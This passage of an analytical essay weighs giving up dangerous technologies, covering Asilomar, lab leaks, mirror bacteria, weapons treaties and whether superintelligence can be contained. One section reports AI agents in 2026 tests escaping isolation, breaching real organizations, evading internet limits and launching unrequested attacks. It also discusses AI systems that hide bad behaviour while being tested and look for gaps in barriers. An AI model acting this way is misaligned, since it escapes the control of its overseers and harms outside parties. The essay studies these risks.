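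Ćirković also thinks that oppression produces destroyers. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, a surveillance state could enlarge the group it was built to stop. By Bostrom's reasoning, this would raise the total risk only modestly. Nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to bring civilization down, so Bostrom treats each tenfold range for that number as about equally likely. If the group has 8,000 people, the range from one to 8,000 covers 3.9 factors of ten. Doubling the group adds 0.3 of a factor, which raises the risk by about 8 percent.

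Superintelligence is currently closer to a bomb that needs enriched uranium than to one made of glass and batteries. Bostrom cites a race to build it as an example of powerful actors having reasons to do something devastating, and his remedy for that problem is global governance rather than freedom tags. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that a ban on advanced AI research and development need not affect most people, who do not own dozens of top AI chips. Existing chatbots could stay, and better ways to verify what chips are doing would allow more uses to continue.

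That is a good answer to the charge of tyranny as long as dangerous AI requires large data centers. If someone learns to build it on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and the ban would begin to resemble Bostrom's surveillance system. Even now, a ban on research would take away some scientists' freedom to pursue their own ideas, which is part of what More feared.

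### Lost protection

Max More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment likewise looks like an easy choice if it requires little sacrifice and might prevent extinction. More, who called aging and death a "serial extinction", replied that relinquishment had practically no chance of success and would do enormous harm, because billions of people would go on dying from diseases that new technology could cure.

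More also said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. No evidence about the size of the risk could settle that disagreement about values. But extinction would also kill people who care more about survival than he does, so a developer who accepts the risk accepts it for them too.

A society that stops developing technology may also be unable to meet other threats. Bostrom notes that people can manage some natural dangers, such as a large meteor, only above a certain level of technology. A civilization that gave up technology too early would remain exposed to them permanently.

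A few decades of delay make very little difference to the risk of extinction from natural causes. Bostrom puts the age of the human species at about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping it out each year, it would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving that long. The true risk is therefore almost certainly much lower, although this record is somewhat biased because only survivors can look back on it.

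Lost protection is a more serious problem when the threat comes from people. A country that gave up biotechnology could not make a vaccine against an engineered virus, which is a strong argument against relinquishing whole fields. The argument is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, since work on vaccines and air filters could continue. Yudkowsky and Soares would exempt medical AI if it had proper oversight and avoided "dangerous generality". They think governments regulate most technology too much, and suggest making up for slower AI progress by building more nuclear power plants and allowing more medical experiments.

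A hostile superintelligence is the one threat that might require a superintelligence to stop it. If one country built a superintelligence and could control it, a country that had given up building one might have no defense.

### The argument from competition with China

This worry now dominates the political debate in the United States. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that in September President Trump worried about losing America's edge over China and said that winning would help deal with AI's risks. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) wrote that Trump's allies dismissed the companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. She thought neither major legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident.

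Trump repeated his position in November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). That wording leaves room for national rules, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quoted him as opposing "robust" regulation, which would leave much less room for them.

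Opponents argue that China will not stop, so if the United States does, China will get superintelligence first and dominate. Like Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, this is a serious objection to the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that both countries can verify.

The argument also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. Bostrom imagines that the calculation before the first atomic test had shown a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that the physicists needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted all of humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom thinks a race to superintelligence could put a leading developer in the same position. Both sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, which is a reason to seek an agreement even if one is hard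 to reach.

Trump's claim that winning would help with the risks holds only if the winner uses its lead to slow down, which his administration has refused to do.

The administration's own policy also gives some support to the idea that governments can control AI at the source. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. A ban on superintelligence would rely on the same ability to track chips and decide who may use them.

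China's president, Xi Jinping, called for more cooperation in July, saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But he was asking countries to share AI, not to slow it down. He urged them to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. If more countries can build advanced AI, more of them would have to join a ban.

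### Doubts that superintelligence is near

Yann LeCun doubts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence at all. He has argued for years that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not reach even human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, whereas a child learns how the physical world works by watching it and acting in it. If he is right, a ban would not address any near-term danger. In 2023, he also accused the heads of leading AI companies of using fears of extinction to win rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

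One of his technical arguments is that a model that writes one word at a time accumulates errors. The arithmetic is the same as for the risk of ruin. If each word independently has a 0.1 percent chance of making the answer irreparably wrong, a 1,000-word answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 5,000-word answer less than 1 percent of the time.

Recent models have weakened this argument because they can notice and correct their mistakes. They now write long mathematical proofs, which would be nearly impossible if they couldn't recover from errors. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, since mathematical ability may not carry over to it. But developers also train models on images and video and let them learn by trial and error, so the next systems may not have the limits of learning from text alone.

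LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, and he is working on a different kind of system that learns to predict what will happen in the world and plans its actions accordingly. His disagreement with the prohibitionists is partly about timing and method. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm for now, because nobody could build one anyway. A general halt would do much more, because it would block useful language models that would never have become dangerous in this way. A cap on training compute might even miss the real danger if his kind of system turns out to need less computation.

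His view also weakens the argument from competition with China. If neither country is close to superintelligence, neither can gain lasting dominance by building it in the next few years, and a United States that slowed down would lose only the ordinary commercial and military advantages of better AI.

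## Whether the danger can be contained

Advocates of full prohibition assume that nobody can contain the technology they fear. Biologists decided in 1975 that laboratories could safely keep most genetically engineered bacteria, but in 2024 a group of biologists concluded that no laboratory could safely keep a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, the bacterium most widely used in laboratories. Strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If an engineered strain got into a laboratory worker, its new genes might spread in ways nobody could predict.

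Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off an experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) then asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

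Nobody could enforce the pause, but every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months.

### Why the Asilomar conference chose containment

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Donald Fredrickson, who soon afterward became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later reconstructed the meeting from tapes and interviews. In his account, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the most forceful participant is the biologist Sydney Brenner, who promoted what he called biological containment. Until then the discussion had mostly concerned walls, air filters and safety cabinets. Brenner wanted researchers to use bacteria and viruses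 so weakened that they could not live outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning.

This idea made agreement possible. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that weakened organisms could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Their main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk, and they defined four levels. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating at the bench. Low-risk work added restricted access and safety cabinets for procedures likely to produce a fine spray. Moderate-risk work also required organisms less able to multiply outside the laboratory, and air pressure lower than in the surrounding rooms so that air would flow in.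 High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, and organisms that had passed rigorous tests of their inability to survive outside.

The conference still ruled out some experiments. Berg and colleagues recommended deferring work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and any culture of more than ten liters whose products might be harmful. In Kurzweil's terms, this was fine-grained relinquishment within a general policy of containment. It was temporary, because the experiments were deferred for lack of a safe enough facility or organism.

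The scientists had several reasons to accept containment for everything else. They expected the research to transform biology and thought most of it could be done on a small scale. They could not measure the danger without doing some of the experiments they were worried about, so a long pause would have left it unmeasured. They could also start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in, and a mistake in the lab would probably be small enough to learn from.

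Self-interest also played a part. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits and government regulation that might follow an accident, and Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. When Berg called for a vote the next day, only four or five people opposed the statement. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter that started the pause. Watson wanted research to resume without the detailed restrictions, and Cohen objected to voting on wording he had not seen. Outside critics in the group Science for the People wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter they sent.

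### What happened to the rules

In July 1976, the NIH issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. One grade of biological containment required strains so weakened that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. But a milliliter of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size, and about 100,000 would survive a ten-liter spill. This is why the guidelines combined weakened strains with physical barriers, and why the conference had worried about large cultures.

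A scientific meeting in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen, and the NIH greatly eased its rules for using that strain in January 1979. By about 1982, local institutions had taken over what little oversight remained. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee that revised the rules, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thought the caution had been prudent given what anyone knew in 1975.

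Advocates of containment often cite Asilomar as their best precedent. It shows that scientists can agree on graded precautions and revise them sensibly. It is much weaker evidence about whether barriers hold, because the engineered bacteria turned out to be nearly harmless. A few very likely escaped without making anyone sick or being noticed. Laboratories that kept organisms already known to be deadly provide better evidence about the barriers.

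### Escapes from laboratories

The last person to die of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, and her darkroom was one floor above the laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, and died a month later. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Official investigators thought the virus had probably traveled up a service duct, but a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and experts still dispute the route. The World Health Organization (WHO) had raised concerns about the laboratory's facilities a few months before the outbreak. Afterward, governments gave up or transferred their stocks until only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially held the virus.

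SARS, a severe respiratory disease, killed nearly 800 people in the 2003 epidemic. After the epidemic ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in three places within eight months.

- In Singapore, a student who was working on a different virus used a sample that had become contaminated with SARS. He recovered and infected nobody else.
- In Taipei, a scientist at a maximum-security laboratory caught the virus while cleaning up spilled waste. He also recovered without infecting anyone.
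- In Beijing, two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill in the spring of 2004, probably because colleagues had failed to inactivate the virus completely before using it in an ordinary laboratory. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The outbreak reached nine cases, and the authorities quarantined hundreds of contacts.

At Pirbright in southern England, a government institute and a vaccine company worked with foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely affects people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. In the summer of 2007 the virus reached nearby farms. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old, damaged drains into soil soaked by heavy rain, and that construction vehicles had carried the mud off the site. Eight farms had infected animals, and officials slaughtered more than 1,500 animals to stop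 the outbreak. People at the site had known for several years that the drains needed work, but the institute, the company and the ministry that licensed them had not settled who would pay.

The staff at these laboratories were trained, had written rules, and knew exactly how dangerous their organisms were. The cause of the accident was usually something ordinary, such as a drain or a sample that someone had not checked. Containing a dangerous organism for decades means keeping up with many such things, long after the people in charge have begun to think about something else. Other accidents may never have come to light. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat for an anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and kept up the story for more than a decade.

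But none of these escapes became a global disaster. Doctors had a vaccine against smallpox, and SARS spreads mainly after symptoms appear, so quarantine works well against it. Veterinarians could kill infected herds. Each time, a second defense stopped an outbreak that containment had failed to prevent. The case for containing an organism therefore depends partly on what would happen after it got out.

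### Why mirror bacteria look different

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right gloves, a property called chirality. All known life builds DNA from right-handed molecules and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. No such organism exists, and natural evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to flip all of a cell's molecules at once. Only people could create one, so the world is completely safe from mirror bacteria as long as nobody does.

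Some researchers had hoped to make mirror bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly to manufacture drugs. Mirror-image drug molecules can last longer in the body because the enzymes that break down natural molecules do not fit them. But immune systems also recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argued that a mirror bacterium could evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

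The group had 38 members, including two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working toward mirror life. Most had at first doubted the danger. They considered the same barriers that had reassured scientists at the Asilomar conference and judged them inadequate.

Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, the kind of biological containment Brenner had promoted. But Adamala and colleagues pointed out that the bacterium might evolve a way around this dependence or that someone might make a mistake. Several such dependencies would lower the chance of escape without eliminating it. Physical barriers would not eliminate it either, since accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories.

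Adamala and colleagues also argued that a weakened mirror bacterium would be safe, at best, but not secure. Once it existed, removing its safeguards would be much easier than creating it had been, and published methods would let others make a version that never had any. So even a laboratory that never leaked could bring about a disaster by showing that a mirror bacterium was possible and how to make one.

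If mirror bacteria escaped, there would be no good backup defense. Special antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. An escaped strain of ordinary *E. coli* has to compete with its natural relatives and evade immune systems that have encountered similar bacteria. A mirror bacterium might face neither obstacle, so one survivor from a spill could be far more dangerous than 100,000 survivors of a weakened natural strain.

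Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, or certain major components, such as a complete mirror genome, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions. Other methods can make those molecules, so giving up the bacterium would sacrifice little. By Perrow's criteria, mirror bacteria clearly belong among the technologies to abandon, because their catastrophic potential is enormous and the alternatives are cheap.

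### Who disagreed, and what institutions have done

Almost nobody has publicly defended making a mirror bacterium. The disputes are about how certain the danger is and how much other research a ban should cover.

A mirror bacterium would be at a disadvantage too. It could not use many of the nutrients around it, though it could feed on those that have no handedness. British government advisers noted that its reversed structure might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Nobody has observed how a whole mirror organism behaves, so the warning rests on experiments with separate molecules and on general knowledge of immunity and ecology. That evidence is thin. Researchers could safely gather more by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which doesn't require building anything that reproduces, but they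 cannot test how a whole organism behaves in an ecosystem without creating the danger.

The disagreement about scope resembles Kurzweil's argument with Joy. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who makes large mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of an organism that is still a distant prospect should not stop valuable molecular research. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, because it would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists regard it as the red line. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate the effects of new science, prefers narrow red lines to sweeping global rules. He warned that public stories about mirror life were going beyond the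 science, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

Institutions have mostly endorsed the distinction between molecules and organisms. A British government roundtable in January 2025 called for separating the two clearly so that regulation would not stifle useful work. That June, nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris, and many felt self-regulation would not be enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had once worked toward a mirror cell, said nearly everyone in the small community interested in making one had agreed not to. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work.

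*Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails to be in place well before anyone can create a mirror organism, and in March 2026 the board urged a dedicated global forum to work out the rules. These recommendations do not bind a laboratory that disagrees, and nobody has yet settled where the forbidden work begins.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, went further in July 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes their view that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. They thought there would be few reliable warning signs, so governments could not wait and adjust their rules as evidence accumulated, as the NIH had done after Asilomar. They wanted the United States to work openly, particularly with China, because materials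 and expertise are too widely available for secrecy to help.

There is still time for that. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, also for RAND, Glickstein (2026) put the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away. This is about the easiest form relinquishment can take, because the scientists are asking people to give up something they do not yet have and hardly need.

### The argument from the halting problem

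In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claim to have proved mathematically that containment is impossible. They based their argument on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can always answer correctly. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

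Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a checker called Harm(*R*, *D*), which takes a program *R* and its input *D* and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people. A perfect guard would run the program only if the checker found it harmless. To show that no such checker exists, they constructed a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* with an input *I* and does two things:

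1. It runs *T* on *I*, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If *T* stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the second step. It is therefore harmful exactly when *T* stops, which means that

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

Anyone with the checker could use it to solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assumed that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, including ones like HaltHarm, and concluded that nobody could compute whether it was safe to let the superintelligence act.

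The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It shows that no procedure can give the right answer for every program, but not that any particular program is impossible to judge. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is obviously harmless. Developers would need to establish the safety of one system, and they could design it to make that easier.

A problem that is unsolvable in general can still be solved in a case people care about, as has since happened with the paper's own example, the busy beaver. Among very simple computers of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that runs the longest. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved, so nobody knew whether the record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps,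 was a busy beaver. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state machine and proved that the record holder was one.

Their definition of containment is also unusually strict. The guard must block every program that would do harm and allow all others. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious guard that blocks everything it cannot prove safe. Such a guard would turn away some harmless programs, perhaps nearly all the useful ones. In practice, people need to know how much usefulness they must give up for safety, and the halting problem does not settle that. Biologists also contain viruses with walls and filters, without predicting what the viruses will do, and the theorem does not apply to such barriers.

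Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that engineers can prove useful facts about restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They thought the method would not help with superintelligence, because a system meant to deal with epidemics and poverty has to take in information about the whole world. They also conceded that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are rightly confident that a phone app will not start a nuclear war, but they doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

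That doubt is reasonable, but it does not come from the theorem. HaltHarm is a few lines long and has no intelligence, and the same theorem applies to ordinary phone apps. If superintelligence is harder to contain than a phone app, the reason must be something the proof leaves out, such as an ability to look for weaknesses in its containment. The proof does rule out a universal AI inspector that could certify every other AI as safe. It does not rule out the guarantee Aguirre demands for each particular system, though nobody knows how to provide one.

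### AI agents that got out of their tests

In 2026, developers gained some direct evidence about containing systems that can plan. AI agents reached real outside systems several times while companies were testing or training them.

The largest known case began on July 11, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. The attack lasted until July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

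METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. Hundreds of agents cooperated across barriers meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, which matters for containment even though they were not trying to seize power.

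Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest case was in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that one model had published malicious software that ran on 15 computer systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed United States government websites over the summer.

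The UK's AI Security Institute also studied such behavior in a full simulation, where it gave an early version of GPT-6 Astra a task with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The released model should do this less often with its safeguards on, but the comparison suggests that more capable models are not automatically easier to contain.

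The known harm from all these incidents was to computer systems and the organizations that owned them. Nobody is known to have died, so by that measure the laboratory escapes were worse. The companies could also stop their agents once they knew what was happening. These were engineering failures, as LeCun rightly says, and so was the leak from the drains at Pirbright. The same kinds of ordinary mistakes could let out a stronger agent, and the important difference would be whether anybody could still shut it down.

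The incidents give little reason for confidence that the companies involved could contain a much more capable system. These companies were among the best-funded AI developers in the world, and they were testing systems whose hacking skills they already took seriously. In two of the cases, the agents' activity went undetected or undisclosed for a week or more. The incidents do not prove that containment must fail, since some of the barriers were badly configured and companies can fix them.

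### What makes a danger containable

The cases differ in four respects that affect how much a barrier has to do.

| Contained thing | Spreads by itself after escaping? | Can people reverse an escape? | Can small trials reveal the danger? | Can it plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered laboratory *E. coli* | Poorly | Rarely necessary | Yes | No |
| Smallpox, SARS, foot-and-mouth | Yes, between hosts | Outbreaks can be stopped, at a cost | Yes | No |
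| Mirror bacteria | Possibly through whole ecosystems | Probably not | Only trials of separate molecules | No |
| AI agents of 2026 | To a limited extent | So far, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Probably, by copying itself | Perhaps not | Only trials of weaker systems | Yes, probably better than its keepers |

Joy's argument began with self-propagation. SARS could propagate itself, but quarantine could still end the outbreak. Self-propagation becomes decisive when nobody can reverse the spread, so mirror bacteria are a stronger case for relinquishment than smallpox research.

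Small trials let people learn about a danger while mistakes still do little harm. Asilomar worked largely because researchers could grow a few milliliters of a weakened strain, see what happened and adjust the rules. Researchers cannot run a comparable trial of a complete mirror bacterium, since the first one might start the disaster. Superintelligence falls between the two, because researchers can test weaker systems, as in the British simulation, but cannot check beforehand whether the results will apply to stronger ones.

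Nothing in the biological cases can plan, and an agent that can plan makes barriers less reliable than their failure rates suggest. A virus gets through a gap only by chance, but an agent can look for gaps, remember the ones it finds and try them in combination. It may also be able to persuade or deceive the people who operate the barriers, so adding guards does not necessarily help.

An AI system's ability to plan can also make trials unreliable. A bacterium grows the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but an AI system that recognizes a test could behave well until the test is over. The better it is at planning, the less its good behavior proves. Developers can still learn from tests that a system fails, but a superintelligence that passed every test might be safe or might only have worked out what its testers wanted to see.

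## How earlier prohibitions have fared

Earlier prohibitions have a mixed record. Their success has depended mostly on how much people wanted what they gave up, whether others could detect violations, and whether a substitute existed.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. The decision followed the first comprehensive review of the subject in over 15 years, according to his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

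Nixon gave up biological weapons that the United States hardly needed and had good reason to keep out of other hands. American tests over the Pacific in the 1960s showed that the weapons could work, as airborne germs infected monkeys on barges far downwind. But a cloud of bacteria drifts with the wind, takes days to make anyone ill and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others also argued that biological weapons were cheap, so perfecting them would mostly teach weaker countries how to threaten the United States.

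The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Britain's first draft would also have prohibited research and provided for investigations, but American and Soviet negotiators took both out. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Convention while it was expanding its own program. Most of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make civilian drugs. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, estimated that about 70,000 Soviet scientists and technicians worked on biological weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. By 1987 they could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a lower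 figure of 25,000 to 32,000 people, which would still make the Soviet program the largest of its kind in the world.

The best chance to discover all this came in the spring of 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but nobody knows the true number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The United States asked for an explanation several times and was told that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. It had no right to inspect the plant, so it could not prove that this was false.

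Western governments learned the program's true scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. According to FAS, he revealed that the program was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that spies are likely to learn about any project that employs many people. At Vector, the institute that studied viruses, about 30 of the 4,200 employees were officially cleared to know that the work was offensive, although many others must have guessed.

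The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons even though the weapons were of little use. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision largely to a few people. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science was far behind, and the armed forces were the best place to get it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend it against officers who thought it achieved nothing. Both men could argue that the Americans had just moved their own program into companies and universities. American intelligence had been feeding the Soviet Union false reports of such a move until 1971, though no known Soviet document shows that the reports influenced the decision.

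Zilinskas reconstructed the motives from interviews and memoirs because the official records remain secret. If he is right, the violation could happen without a clear military purpose for the weapons, because some scientists and officers stood to gain and nobody could prove the Americans had stopped. Inspections would have made cheating harder and given honest officials evidence that the other side was keeping its word.

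President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program to end. British and American teams visited some civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Convention. The State Department still lists suspected violators, and Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes its assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program. Such claims are hard to check because a plant that makes protein for animal feed has much the same equipment as one that makes anthrax. Iraq used such a plant to make anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

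### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare their stocks and factories. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then watch the destruction of the weapons and visit ordinary chemical plants. Eight countries declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in Kentucky by July 2023. China declared a small former program, and the OPCW had confirmed its dismantling in more than 500 inspections by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

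The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in a type and quantity that suit that use. Chemists therefore cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. But because chlorine can be used both to treat water and to make weapons, an inspector who finds a cylinder of it may be unable to tell what it is for.

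Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, which an international mission removed or destroyed. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks from 2017 onward. Russia finished destroying its declared stock, the largest in the world, in September 2017. Less than six months later, a former spy was poisoned with a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported that by 2022 the State Department considered Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria to be in breach of the treaty.

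The inspectors were good at checking what countries declared but much worse at finding what countries hid. Members can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first quarter century. Destroying 72,000 tons was still a large gain in safety, because an army needs hundreds of tons of gas to fight a war, even though a few drops are enough for an assassination.

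Here too, the countries that disarmed gave up fairly little. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive gas, and modern armies have more effective weapons. Chemical weapons remained useful mainly to governments that wanted to terrorize unprotected civilians or kill one person quietly, and these are the uses that have continued.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because governments valued them highly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. It drew on a report by a committee that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The report had concluded that inspection alone would fail, since a country with its own uranium plants could always switch them to making bombs. The committee wanted an international agency to own the uranium mines and plants. Any plant owned by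 a country would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what the country intended to do with it.

Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to admit inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could check on anyone else. The talks had deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

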